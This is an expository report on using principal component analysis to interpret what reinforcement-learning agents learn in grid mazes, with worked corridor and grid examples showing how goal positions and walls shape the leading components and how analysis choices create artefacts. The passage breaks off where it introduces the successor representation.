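# Principal component analysis of what reinforcement-learning agents have learned: how goals and walls show up in the leading components

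## Agents, value tables, principal components and what each point stands for

Principal component analysis, or PCA, is a statistical method that replaces a large table of numbers with a few new variables. Each is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights chosen to keep as much of the table's variation as possible. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, trace it to early papers by Pearson and Hotelling, and add that it was not feasible on data that were more than trivially small until electronic computers were available. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent is a program that chooses actions and improves by trial and reward. What the agent has learned ends up in a table of values or in the activity of a neural network, and neither is easy to read. The table for a 4×4 maze with four possible moves per cell has 64 numbers, and the tables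 for 100 such mazes have 6,400 (own arithmetic).

Researchers therefore run PCA on these numbers, make a scatter plot of the result, and colour each point by where the goal or the wall was. What a pattern means depends on what each point stands for and on a few decisions the analyst makes about the table before plotting.

### A maze, its rewards and the Q-matrix

*A framework for the emergence and analysis of language* (Wieczorek, Tchumatchenko and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical four-by-four grid maze. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and moves one cell right, up, left or down with each action. One cell is the goal, and in the training mazes at most one other cell is a wall. The agent loses 0.1 for every action and 0.5 for hitting a wall, and it gains 2 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. The agent's state is the cell it occupies. Throughout, a task is one maze with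 a fixed set of walls and a fixed goal cell.

The formal name for such a set-up is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state follows which, and a reward function. Botteghi, Poel and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Dimensional State and Action Representation Learning with MDP Homomorphism Metrics*, write the quantity that the agent should maximise as

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t),$$

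the sum of all rewards to come, each multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. Wieczorek and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a goal reward of 2 that lies ten steps ahead counts as about 1.81 (own arithmetic). Discounting makes short routes better than long ones. A cost per step has the same effect, and *Towards Adapting Reinforcement Learning Agents to New Tasks* (2024) accordingly leaves $\gamma$ at 1 in a small grid where each step after the first costs one point.

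A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. The Q-matrix is the table of these numbers for every state and action of one task. Its entries satisfy the Bellman equation. In words, a move is worth the reward it brings at once plus the discounted worth of the best move from the cell where it lands:

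$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The value of a state is its largest Q-value, $V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$, and the best policy picks the action with that Q-value. Some authors also define a value $V^{\pi}$ for any policy $\pi$. Fixing the policy removes the maximum from the equation, and *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) writes the whole table of values as one vector, $V^{\pi}=(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}r$, where $r$ lists the reward of each state and $P^{\pi}$ lists the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

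A learning agent solves these equations only approximately. The agents of Wieczorek and colleagues are small neural networks, trained to reduce the average squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation on the moves they have tried. Their Q-matrices are therefore estimates, and some of the scatter in a plot of them will come from training.

In a tiny maze the exact numbers take a minute by hand. Take a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from the left, with two actions, left (L) and right (R). The step that enters the goal earns 1, everything else earns 0, a bump against the end leaves the agent where it is, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Put the goal in cell 3. A step right from cell 2 is worth 1. A step right from cell 1 earns nothing but leads to cell 2, so it is worth 0.5×1 = 0.5. A step left from cell 2 leads to cell 1, whose best move is worth 0.5, so it is worth 0.25.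 The agent never acts from cell 3, because the episode ends there; let the table hold zeros for it. Doing the same for the other two goals gives three Q-matrices, here each laid out as a single row (own arithmetic):

| Goal in | 1L | 1R | 2L | 2R | 3L | 3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| cell 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| cell 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

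### Principal components, step by step

PCA starts from a data matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Each row represents one thing under study as a point in $p$-dimensional space. For the corridor, $n=3$ and $p=6$.

The analyst first subtracts from every column its mean, which moves the centre of the cloud of points to the origin. Call the result $X^{*}$. From it comes the covariance matrix

$$S=\frac{1}{n-1}X^{*\top}X^{*},$$

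a $p\times p$ table of how the columns vary together. The aim is a direction $a$ of length one along which the points spread as widely as possible. The variance along $a$ is $a^{\top}Sa$, and maximising it under the condition $a^{\top}a=1$ leads, as Jolliffe and Cadima show, to the equation $Sa=\lambda a$. So $a$ is an eigenvector of $S$, a direction that $S$ stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along it. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component (PC1). PC2 is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to PC1, and so on down.

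The $p$ entries of $a$ are the loadings, one weight for each original column. The products $X^{*}a$ are the scores, one coordinate for each row, and a PCA plot shows these scores. The explained variance of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of the eigenvalues. Jolliffe and Cadima use "principal component" for the column of scores, but many others use it for the direction, as this report does.

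Most software computes the same result using the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors the centred matrix as $X^{*}=ULA^{\top}$. The columns of $A$ are the loadings, the columns of $UL$ are the scores, and the squared diagonal entries of the diagonal matrix $L$, divided by $n-1$, are the variances. The SVD saves memory because it doesn't require building the covariance matrix, which takes up 18.6 gigabytes for a table with 50,000 columns (Kim and You, 2023, *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*).

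PCA of the corridor gives two components, which explain 62.5% and 37.5% of the variance (this report's own arithmetic, as are all the corridor figures that follow). For goals in cells 1, 2 and 3, the scores are 0.49, −0.99 and 0.49 on PC1, and 0.66, 0 and −0.66 on PC2. PC1 separates the middle goal from the two end goals, and PC2 separates left from right. The PC1 loadings are 0.42 for each of the two entries of cell 2, −0.51 for each inward step from an end cell, and −0.25 for each bump against an end, so a task scores high on PC1 when moves from the middle cell are worth a lot and moves from the ends are worth little.

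Jolliffe and Cadima also give the geometrical reason for trusting this kind of plot, which is that the plane of the first two components has the smallest sum of squared distances to the points. PCA only rotates the cloud of points and drops dimensions, whereas t-SNE and UMAP, two popular alternatives, distort distances to keep neighbours together. How well the plot represents the points depends on the share of variance it keeps. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% of the variance as a common, "if subjective", cut-off for deciding how many components to keep, and observe that people often keep two or three, whatever the share, because they need to draw a graph.

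### What one row stands for

Data from the same trained agents can be arranged in several tables, and PCA will find leading components in any of them. Four arrangements appear in work on reinforcement learning.

#### One row per task

If each Q-matrix is laid out as one long row, as in the corridor table, each point stands for a task. The row is a task representation, a vector that describes a whole maze and its goal. A shorter code made from the Q-matrix, such as the five-number messages that Wieczorek and colleagues train a network to produce, can replace the row. We can use this arrangement to find out which tasks have similar solutions, and whether moving the goal or moving a wall changes the solution more.

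Such a plot does not represent individual moments within a task, so it cannot show where the agent was when it changed direction or what its network computed on the way. The distance between two points also does not measure a difference in behaviour. In the corridor, the entries for cell 1 are 0.5 and 1 when the goal is in cell 2, and 0.25 and 0.5 when it is in cell 3. This change moves the point, but the best action in cell 1 is "right" both times.

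#### One row per state

Here each row is a cell of one maze, and the columns hold that cell's value under many different goals or policies. Two cells lie close together in the plot if they are about equally good starting points under each goal or policy. This arrangement can show whether the learned values reflect the layout of the maze, for instance whether two cells on either side of a wall end up far apart.

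Bellemare and colleagues give the theoretical case for applying principal component analysis to value functions. They prove that if each state is described by only $d$ numbers, and many value functions are approximated by weighted sums of those numbers, then the principal components of the set of value functions minimise the average squared error. The first component is the unit vector $u$ that maximises the average of $(u^{\top}V)^2$ over the value functions $V$. Its entry for each state is that state's first coordinate, and the next $d-1$ components supply the other coordinates.

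The value functions chosen as columns limit what the components can show. In a maze of four connected rooms, Bellemare and colleagues trained networks to predict different sets of value functions from 16 features per cell. Features trained on the value function of a single random-walk policy captured the general distance to the goal and little else. Another set contained 1,000 value functions from policies that make the value high in some randomly chosen cells and low in others. Features trained on this set captured the rooms and the paths between distant cells. An SVD of the value functions gave the same results. Features trained on the value functions of 1,000 policies with a randomly chosen action for each cell did worse than either, because almost all of those policies keep the agent away from the goal.

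A plot of states has no points for tasks, because each goal is a column of the table. Finding out whether two goals call for similar solutions therefore requires the loadings or another table. The difference between plotting states and plotting tasks disappears in a single maze where the agent can undo every move and every open cell serves once as the goal. The value of a cell then depends only on the number of steps between the cell and the goal, which is the same in both directions. This makes the table of goals against cells symmetric, so its rows give the same picture whether they are read as tasks or as states. The symmetry no longer holds when the table covers several mazes or contains Q-values instead of values.

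#### One row per moment

For agents built from neural networks, the data are usually activations. The analyst runs the agent and records the output of every hidden unit (a unit between input and output) at every step. Each step becomes one row of the data, a state representation, which is a vector for one moment within a task. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) similarly analyze recordings of mice when they run two older methods for comparison. They reduce each method's internal code for every time step to its first ten principal components, then use those components to group the time steps.

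Such a table can show whether activity inside the network varies with the agent's position, its next action or the time since the start. It cannot separate variables that always change together in the recording. If an agent always walks the same route, it is in the same cell at the same step every time, so a component that follows position follows time equally well. The table also gives more weight to cells where the agent spends more steps, since a cell where it stays for fifty steps contributes fifty rows.

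Successive moments resemble each other, and this alone can produce arcs or loops in a PCA plot. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's finding that PCA produces wave-shaped components from signals that change smoothly in time or space and are shifted copies of one another, even when nothing in the data oscillates. These components often form interpretable-looking shapes when plotted against each other. An arc or loop in a plot of moments is therefore weak evidence of a cycle in the network until the analyst has ruled out smoothness as the cause.

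#### One row per trained agent

The last arrangement has one row per trained agent and is the natural one for checking whether training leads to the same solution each time. Q-values work as columns because the entry for "cell 2, right" means the same thing for every agent. Raw activations from separate networks do not belong in shared columns, because training from a different random start can put the same function in a different unit, so unit 7 of one network has no particular relation to unit 7 of another.

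Wieczorek and colleagues train one agent, which they call a teacher, for each task, so each row of their data represents both a task and an agent. With only one row per task, it is impossible to tell how much of the distance between two points comes from the mazes and how much from chance variation in training. To separate the two, someone would have to train several agents on the same task and measure how far their points scatter.

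Value tables can also differ because some agents have trained for longer than others. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) examines how a value table approaches its final state under gradual updates with a fixed policy. In its small example, the table first approaches a line in the direction (1, 1), along which all values rise or fall together, and then moves along it to its limit. This happens because an error common to all states shrinks more slowly than any other error, at a rate proportional to $1-\gamma$, which is only 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99. If training times vary across agents, the leading component may well be this common level, and would then reflect differences in training time rather than in the solutions learned.

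### Centring, rescaling and cells without a value

Subtracting the column means is part of the definition of PCA, but people who compute it through the SVD have to do it themselves, and some forget. Without this centring, the first direction has to account for the distance of the whole cloud of points from the origin. The uncentred corridor has three directions instead of two, and the first carries 59.5% of the sum of squares. This direction lies within 13 degrees of the mean row and all three tasks have positive scores on it, so it mostly reflects the fact that Q-values are positive.

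Kim and You work out when centring matters. If the mean points along the true first component, the centred and uncentred analyses share all their directions, and only the size of the first changes. If the mean is long compared with the spread of the data, the first uncentred direction lies close to the mean. Kim and You find that the folk advice to skip this direction and use the second onward is approximately justified in this case. On a classic data set of 150 iris flowers, the plots with and without centring had a similar overall shape, though most individual points had moved.

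Leaving out the centring can also be deliberate. The theorem of Bellemare and colleagues uses uncentred squares because the aim there is to reconstruct the values themselves, including their average level. Readers need to know whether a table was centred and also what its rows and columns are, because turning the table on its side changes what centring removes. With tasks as rows, centring removes the average value of each entry over all tasks, while with states as rows it removes the average value of each goal over all cells. Jolliffe and Cadima mention that some fields subtract the row means as well as, or instead of, the column means. In a table with tasks as rows, that would remove the overall level of each task, such as the advantage of a central goal, which is nearer to most cells.

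PCA maximises variance, and a column can have a large variance simply because its numbers are large. The usual remedy is to divide every column by its standard deviation, which amounts to analysing correlations instead of covariances. Jolliffe and Cadima recommend this when the columns have different units. Q-values all have the unit of reward, and doubling every reward doubles the whole table without changing the components, so covariance is the sensible default. Standardising changes little in the corridor, where the shares of variance go from 62.5% and 37.5% to 66% and 34%. It can do harm in a large table, because it gives an entry that hardly differs between tasks the same weight as one that differs a lot, and so magnifies small training errors. The choice is less clear for hidden units, since a unit's numerical range may have little to do with its importance to the rest of the network.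 Any unit that never changes has to be dropped before standardising, because its standard deviation is zero.

The third decision is what number to store for cells that have no learned value. A table with a column for every cell includes cells that the agent can never enter. The Bellman equation gives no value for these, so the analyst has to choose one. Wieczorek and colleagues store 0 for wall cells. In the corridor, the goal cell also has no learned value, because the agent never acts from it, and the table above has zeros there. Suppose the analyst stores 1 instead, the highest value in the table, reasoning that no cell is better than the goal. The agents, their policies and every learned value stay the same, but the component that separates left from right goes from 37.5% of the variance to 82.5% and becomes PC1, while the one that separates the middle from the ends drops to 17.5%.

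Walls can produce the same effect. A cell that is a wall in one maze is open in most of the others, so its columns mix one made-up filler value with many learned ones. If the filler differs from the learned values by $\delta$, each such column adds about $\delta^2$ to the total sum of squares. A wall cell in a maze with four actions has four of these columns, and they all change together, which produces a strong component. To check for this, one can repeat the analysis with another filler, restrict it to cells that are open in every maze, or fill each gap with the column's mean, which puts the entry at exactly zero after centring. A "wall component" that disappears under these changes came from the filler.

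### How many components there can be

Three points always lie in a plane, so two components explain all the variance in the corridor's three rows, whatever numbers they contain. In general, a table with $n$ rows and $p$ columns has at most $\min(n-1, p)$ components with nonzero variance after centring.

The limit on the number of components inflates the percentages of variance explained in small studies. Five trained agents give at most four components, so if the agents did not differ systematically and the variance fell evenly on all four, the first two would still explain 50% of it (own arithmetic). Jolliffe and Cadima add that when columns far outnumber rows, a sample's components can bear little resemblance to the population's.

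Repeated rows in a table do not increase the number of components it can have. Wang and colleagues study a 3×3 grid with nine goals and learn 64 features for each of the 36 pairs of cell and action. They report that eight components explain most of the variance in these features, and conclude that the features occupy a low-dimensional space. But their method derives the features from the cell to which each action leads, and there are only nine such cells. If the features depend on nothing else, the 36 rows contain nine distinct points, which allow at most eight components. Wang and colleagues do not draw this connection, but their result may reflect the size of the grid more than the behaviour in it.

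The sign of a component is arbitrary. If $a$ solves $Sa=\lambda a$, so does $-a$, and which one appears depends on the software. A plot in which goals on the left have negative scores therefore shows the same result as its mirror image, and only the pattern of signs within one component is meaningful. When two components have equal variance, their directions are also arbitrary, because any rotation of the pair is an equally good solution. Such ties are likely in mazes. In an open square grid with a goal in every cell, left–right and up–down are interchangeable, so a component that varies with the goal's column in one analysis may vary diagonally in the next.

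## How goal positions appear in the leading components

In an open maze, the first principal components of a table with one row per task usually vary mainly with the goal's position. The pattern that goal positions form in these components depends mostly on the maze's geometry, so an analyst can predict it before training any agent.

### One variable on two components

Take the three-cell corridor again, but let every step cost 1, leave out discounting and end the episode at the goal. With the goal in cell $g$, the value of cell $s$ is then $-|s-g|$, minus the number of steps left. The goal cell needs no filler this time, because an agent standing on the goal has zero steps left. The table has one row per goal, and the last two columns give the scores (own arithmetic, as for all the small mazes below):

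| Goal in | cell 1 | cell 2 | cell 3 | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | √2 | −1/3 |
| cell 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| cell 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −√2 | −1/3 |

The column means are −1, −2/3 and −1, and subtracting them leaves the rows (1, −1/3, −1), (0, 2/3, 0) and (−1, −1/3, 1). The first and third columns are negatives of each other, and the middle column is uncorrelated with both. PC1 therefore has loadings (1, 0, −1)/√2 and PC2 has loadings (0, 1, 0). The squared scores add up to 4 on PC1 and 2/3 on PC2, so the two components account for 6/7 and 1/7 of the variance.

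PC1 orders the goals from left to right. PC2 separates the middle goal from the two ends, so the three points form an arch. The tasks differ only in goal position $g$, and both scores are functions of it: $\sqrt{2}\,(2-g)$ on PC1 and $2/3-(g-2)^2$ on PC2. The vertical axis therefore doesn't need a second property of the tasks to explain it. PC2 could fairly be called "centrality", since a central goal is closer to the average cell, but centrality is itself determined by position.

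The discounted Q-matrices of this corridor gave the same two patterns in the opposite order, because of the zeros stored for the goal cell.

The arch exists because distances between the rows don't add up as they would on a straight line. The rows for goals 1 and 2 differ by one in every cell, so their squared distance is 3, as it is for goals 2 and 3. On a straight line, the squared distance between goals 1 and 3 would be 12. It is only 8, because cell 2 is one step from either end and has the same value for both goals. The point for goal 2 therefore lies off the line between the other two.

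Longer corridors behave in the same way. Moving the goal by one cell changes each value by exactly 1, so neighbouring goals have similar rows and the points form a chain. Goals further apart differ by less than the sum of the small steps between them, since a cell that lies between two goals gets closer to the moving goal for a while and then further away again. So the chain bends. With five cells, the scores are:

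| Goal in | cell 1 | cell 2 | cell 3 | cell 4 | cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 3.15 | 1.95 | 0 | −1.95 | −3.15 |
| PC2 | −1.16 | 0.53 | 1.27 | 0.53 | −1.16 |

PC1 explains 82.6% of the variance, PC2 explains 14.7%, and PC3 and PC4 together explain the remaining 2.7%. Along the corridor, the scores change sign once on PC1, twice on PC2, three times on PC3 and four times on PC4. As the corridor gets longer, the shares of PC1 and PC2 change little, settling at about 82% and 16%. An analyst who finds roughly these percentages in a long, narrow maze can explain them by the step count alone.

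### Shifted copies, horseshoes and waves

A calculation from neuroscience also helps explain where the second component comes from. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* reports that some components of recordings from monkeys looked like the first and second derivatives of the leading one, and describes them as probable artefacts of pooling neurons from different sessions. If every neuron carries the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, but with a small time shift $\tau$ that differs between neurons, each response is $z(t+\tau)\approx z(t)+\tau z'(t)$. The derivative $z'$ then appears as a separate component even though there is only one signal.

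Moving a goal shifts the value function in much the same way. Let $V(s)$ be the values for a goal in the middle of the corridor and let the goal move by $\delta$. Carrying the expansion one term further gives

$$V(s-\delta)\approx V(s)-\delta\,V'(s)+\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{2}\,V''(s).$$

Centring removes most of the first term, leaving the slope of the value function, weighted by $\delta$, and its curvature, weighted by $\delta^2$. Plotting $\delta$ against $\delta^2$ gives a parabola, which is the arch. In the three-cell corridor, the slope and curvature match PC1 and PC2 exactly. The values for the middle goal are (−1, 0, −1). They rise on the left and fall on the right, matching PC1's pattern of (1, 0, −1), and bend only at the middle cell, matching PC2's pattern of (0, 1, 0). For goals far from the middle, the shift is no longer small, so the expansion is only roughly accurate.

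Statisticians knew the arch long before anyone plotted value tables. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, mention examples from archaeology, ecology and psychology, where it is also called the Guttman effect. One survey of ecological factors across Belgium produced a strong horseshoe that closely followed altitude. They themselves studied the votes of 401 members of the United States House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. Multidimensional scaling, which looks for points that reproduce the distances between items, produced two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA applied directly to the votes gave a similar picture.

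To explain the shape, Diaconis and colleagues place the members of one party at equal intervals on a line. If the method had the exact distances along the line, it would give the line back. They replace each distance $d$ by $1-e^{-d}$, which is nearly $d$ for close neighbours and levels off for members far apart, because real data are informative about small differences and say little about large ones. For members at positions $x$ between 0 and 1, the two leading coordinates are then approximately

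$$\sin\big(3.67\,(x-\tfrac12)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(6.39\,(x-\tfrac12)\big),$$

the second up to a constant. Again there is one hidden variable and two coordinates that depend on it.

This model carries over almost unchanged to discounted values. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, steps themselves carry no reward or penalty, and each step of delay multiplies the value by $\gamma$, so that $V(s)=\gamma^{|s-g|}$. In a corridor of 100 cells with $\gamma=0.99$, the value at one end for a goal at the other is about $1/e$, or 0.37, and the table of values is nearly the matrix $e^{-|i-j|/n}$ that underlies the horseshoe. The goals' scores on PC1 therefore follow the same sine curve. The curve is largest in magnitude about 7% of the way in from each end, so a goal in the last cell scores slightly closer to zero than one seven cells further in. Following the horseshoe still gives the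 goals in the correct order, but sorting them by PC1 misorders those near the ends. Diaconis and colleagues find the same pattern in Congress, where the most extreme members sit slightly inside the tips of the horseshoe. They also correct a common claim that the second coordinate is a quadratic function of the first. Because the ends curl in, it isn't a function of the first at all. Without discounting, the curl disappears because PC1 follows half a cosine wave, which falls steadily from one end of the corridor to the other.

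Discounting also affects how much of the variance the first two components can hold. In the 100-cell corridor, PC1 alone holds about 79%. If $\gamma$ is close to zero, however, each goal affects almost nothing beyond its own cell, so the goals' tables are all about equally far apart. Sixteen goals would then give fifteen components of equal size, and the first two would hold 13% of the variance. The smooth, ordered plots therefore depend on each goal affecting the values of distant cells.

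Shinn's result on "phantom oscillations" is related. It shows that PCA finds waves in smooth, shifted signals, and the value functions of neighbouring goals are signals of this kind, with cells in place of time steps. Dyer and Kording connect the result to an old finding about images, whose principal components are also waves because brightness varies smoothly from point to point. They warn that very different data sets can share a smooth, slowly varying profile and therefore yield similar components. In a plot of goals, an arch with the goals in order appears whether the values came from a neural network, an exact calculation or the formula $-|s-g|$. The arch is therefore good evidence that the agent's values fall off with distance from the goal, but it doesn't support any particular account of how the agent stores them. Showing that PC2 has a second meaning would require finding something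 in the scores that the goal's position doesn't predict.

### Rings, squares and tied components

Joining the ends of a corridor makes the waves exact. In a ring of four cells, the undiscounted values for a goal in cell 1 are (0, −1, −2, −1), and moving the goal rotates this row. Every column has mean −1, so the centred rows are (1, 0, −1, 0), (0, 1, 0, −1) and their negatives. Two components each explain half of the variance. In the plot, the four goals sit at the corners of a square, forming a closed loop that here does correspond to a closed loop in the maze.

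In *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, Park (2024) proves a general version for physical models such as grids of magnetic spins. He assumes that the grid wraps around at its edges and that shifting a configuration doesn't change its probability. For large samples, the principal components are then approximately Fourier modes, which are sine and cosine waves that fit a whole number of times into the grid. Each component's variance is approximately the average squared size of its wave in the data, so one can find the components without solving for eigenvectors. In a ring maze with one task per cell, the set of tasks is complete, so the result is exact. A sine and a cosine of the same wavelength have equal variance because they are the same wave with different starting points. An ordinary maze has edges, and shifting a goal by one cell near an edge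 doesn't give a shifted copy of the whole table. Park's theorem therefore gives a reason to expect wavy components in a maze, but it doesn't determine their exact form.

An open square grid has ties for a different reason. In a 3×3 grid with moves in four directions, the number of steps to the goal is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance. The value table is thus the sum of two corridor tables, one for the goal's column and one for its row. With a task for each of the nine goals, PCA gives four components:

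| Component | Share of variance | What the scores separate |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 42.9% | left from right |
| PC2 | 42.9% | top from bottom |
| PC3 | 9.5% | centre from corners |
| PC4 | 4.8% | middles of the top and bottom edges from middles of the left and right edges |

A plot of PC1 against PC2 shows the nine goals in an exact 3×3 grid, arranged as they are in the maze. The curvature that produced the corridor's arch now appears in PC3 and PC4, so a plot of PC1 against PC3 shows the arch again.

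However, the labels in the first two rows of the table are arbitrary, because the two components explain equal shares of the variance. Rotating both by 45 degrees makes PC1 run from one corner of the maze to the opposite corner and PC2 run along the other diagonal. The map becomes a diamond, but each component still explains 42.9% of the variance and the two still span the same plane.

When a maze is longer in one direction than the other, the two directions no longer explain equal shares of the variance. In a grid three cells wide and two high, the left–right component explains 57.8% of the variance, the top–bottom component 32.5%, and the arch along the long side 9.6%. The left–right component comes first because goals can be further apart along the long side.

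Stretching the maze further can hide its shorter dimension from a plot of the first two components. In a strip six cells long and two high, position along the strip accounts for 72.7% of the variance, the arch it produces accounts for 13.2%, and the top–bottom difference comes third with 11.7%. The plot shows a clean arch of six points, each of which is two goals, one directly above the other, with identical scores on both axes. The arch reflects only position along the strip. The agent's values also distinguish the two rows, but that difference is in the third component, which the plot leaves out.

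In trained agents, two components never have exactly equal variance, because small errors in the values always give some direction more. A similar near-tie appears in votes in Congress. The model of Diaconis and colleagues predicts that the second and third components have equal variance, but their eigenvalues in the data are 0.00764 and 0.00634, against 0.132 for the first. The researchers suppose that noise has singled out two directions, and guess that both still lie in the plane the theory predicts. For a maze, this would mean that retraining the agents could rotate the map by any angle without otherwise changing it.

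A theorem in the same paper quantifies how far apart two eigenvalues need to be for a predicted component to be accurate. Suppose a predicted unit vector satisfies the eigenvector equation up to an error $\varepsilon$, and the nearest different eigenvalue lies at a distance $s$ greater than $\varepsilon$. Then the matrix has an eigenvector within $\varepsilon/(s-\varepsilon)$ of the prediction. If the gap is ten times the error, the component is off by at most about 0.11. If the gap is only twice the error, the bound is 1, which allows the component to be 60 degrees from the prediction. Anyone interpreting PC1 alone should therefore first check how far its variance exceeds that of PC2 and, if the two are close, compare the planes spanned by PC1 and PC2 between training runs.

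### Values as products of state and goal features

PCA of a task table also amounts to a claim about how the values are built. Keeping $d$ components means approximating every value by

$$V(s,g)\approx m(s)+\sum_{k=1}^{d}t_k(g)\,a_k(s),$$

where $m(s)$ is the average value of cell $s$ over all goals, $t_k(g)$ is the score of goal $g$ on component $k$ and $a_k(s)$ is the loading of cell $s$. Each goal has $d$ numbers, each cell has $d$ numbers, and multiplying and adding them gives the value. The same idea can serve as the design of an agent. A universal value function approximator is a network that takes both the state and the goal as input, and one way to build it is to compute a list of features for each and multiply the two lists together. Such a network can produce sensible values for a goal it has never trained on, provided that it assigns suitable features to the new goal.

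The product form relies on the table of values having low rank, where rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build every row. With $d$ features, the rank can be at most $d$, or $d+1$ if the average is stored separately. The low-rank assumption is not strictly true even for simple mazes, since the centred table of an $n$-cell corridor has rank $n-1$, the highest possible with $n$ goals. It is still useful because the components' variances fall quickly, roughly as the inverse fourth power of the component's number in a long corridor.

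The number of nonzero components also depends on how reward is counted. The undiscounted 3×3 grid has only four because its table is a sum of two corridor tables. A 10×10 grid with 100 goals would have 18 out of a possible 99. If instead the goal gives a reward of 1, steps give no reward, and rewards are discounted, the value is $\gamma$ raised to the horizontal distance times $\gamma$ raised to the vertical distance. The table is then a product of two corridor tables, and for any $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1 the nine goals of the 3×3 grid produce eight nonzero components, the maximum for nine rows. The best moves are the same in both versions, so the number of nonzero components is a poor measure of how complicated the agent's behaviour is.

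The share of variance also does not show whether an approximation is good enough to act on. In the five-cell corridor, PC1 and the column means reproduce 82.6% of the variance, and an agent that always steps to the neighbouring cell with the higher approximated value makes the right move from every cell for every goal. In a corridor of 100 cells, the share is almost the same, but for a goal in cell 75 the approximated values peak around cell 78, so the agent would walk past the goal if reaching it did not end the episode.

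Wang and colleagues use the product form for Q-values. They write $Q(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}u$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of features, which they call motifs, that all tasks share, and $u$ is a list of weights for one task. The form follows from two assumptions. The first is that the probability of landing in state $s'$ factors as $P(s'|s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\mu(s')\,q(s')$, with $\mu$ a second set of features and $q$ a fixed distribution over states. The second is that the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, $r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}w$. Put both into the Bellman equation and $\phi(s,a)$ comes out as a common factor:

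$$Q(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Big[w+\gamma\sum_{s'}V(s')\,\mu(s')\,q(s')\Big].$$

The bracketed term is $u$. Changing the goal changes $w$ and $V$, and therefore $u$, but not $\phi$, which depends only on where each action leads. The required rank therefore depends on the maze's transitions rather than on the values. There must be enough features to describe all the transitions, regardless of the number of goals.

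### Nine goals and eight components

The 3×3 experiment of Wang and colleagues seems to test this directly, because it has nine tasks and eight components carry most of the variance in the motifs. In each task, the agent earns reward for moving towards one target cell. The method learns the motifs from simulated trajectories and then infers the reward in each task. The inferred rewards correlate with the true ones at 0.96.

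The limit of eight is more likely to come from the nine cells in which a move can end than from the nine tasks, because the rows of the analysed table are pairs of cell and action. Both explanations give eight, after subtracting one for centring, only because the experiment has as many goals as cells.

Wang and colleagues also show that the smallest sufficient number of motifs equals the number of states, not the number of tasks. In the small grid, the reward maps are blurred and wrong with fewer than nine motifs and nearly perfect with nine or more. They also analyse recordings of mice in a branching labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points, where they distinguish only three tasks: seeking water, returning home and exploring. There, 64 motifs were too few to recover realistic rewards and 127 were enough, whereas a handful would have sufficed if the number of tasks set the minimum.

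The number eight can arise without any learning or goals. The transitions of the 3×3 grid can be written as a table with 36 rows, one for each cell and action, and nine columns, with a 1 in the column of the cell where the move ends and 0 elsewhere. If a bump against the edge leaves the agent in place, each cell is the end point of exactly four moves. A corner, for example, receives two moves from its neighbours and two bumps. The centred table therefore has eight components, each with 12.5% of the variance.

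A tie of that size makes individual components hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe their first component as a movement from the middle-right cell towards the bottom-left cell, because it is positive for moves into the bottom-left cell and negative for moves into the region of the middle-right one. Its weight is strongly positive in the task whose target is the bottom-left cell and strongly negative in the task whose target is the middle-right cell. Some agreement of this kind is to be expected, because the weights have to reproduce the rewards, and a task that rewards moves into a cell will tend to put positive weight on any component that is positive for those moves. Training the motifs may well have broken the tie and made this contrast larger than others. But as the paper notes, any invertible linear transformation of the motifs, with a matching change in the weights, leaves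 every transition and every Q-value the same. Such a transformation can stretch some directions and shrink others so that PCA ranks a different contrast first.

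## How walls appear in the components

How walls appear in a PCA plot depends on whether they change between tasks. If the walls stay in place and only the goal moves, the walls can distort the layout of the maze's cells in the plot. Two cells that touch in the maze may lie far apart in the plot because a wall runs between them. If the walls differ from task to task, the wall's position becomes a variable like the goal's position, and researchers can check which components vary with it.

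*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) trains a transformer, a type of neural network for sequences, on two sets of tasks. In the 5×5 grid tasks, the connections between cells are always the same, and only the rewarded cell varies. In the branching mazes, each training task has its own randomly drawn tree, so the connections vary too. A component of the grid tasks can reflect the grid's layout, but it cannot separate one layout from another, because all the grid tasks share the same layout.

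### The successor representation and the graph Laplacian

For fixed walls, the theory starts with an agent that wanders at random. Let $T(s,s')$ be the probability that one step takes the agent from cell $s$ to cell $s'$. The successor representation is the matrix

$$M=I+\gamma T+\gamma^2T^2+\dots=(I-\gamma T)^{-1}.$$

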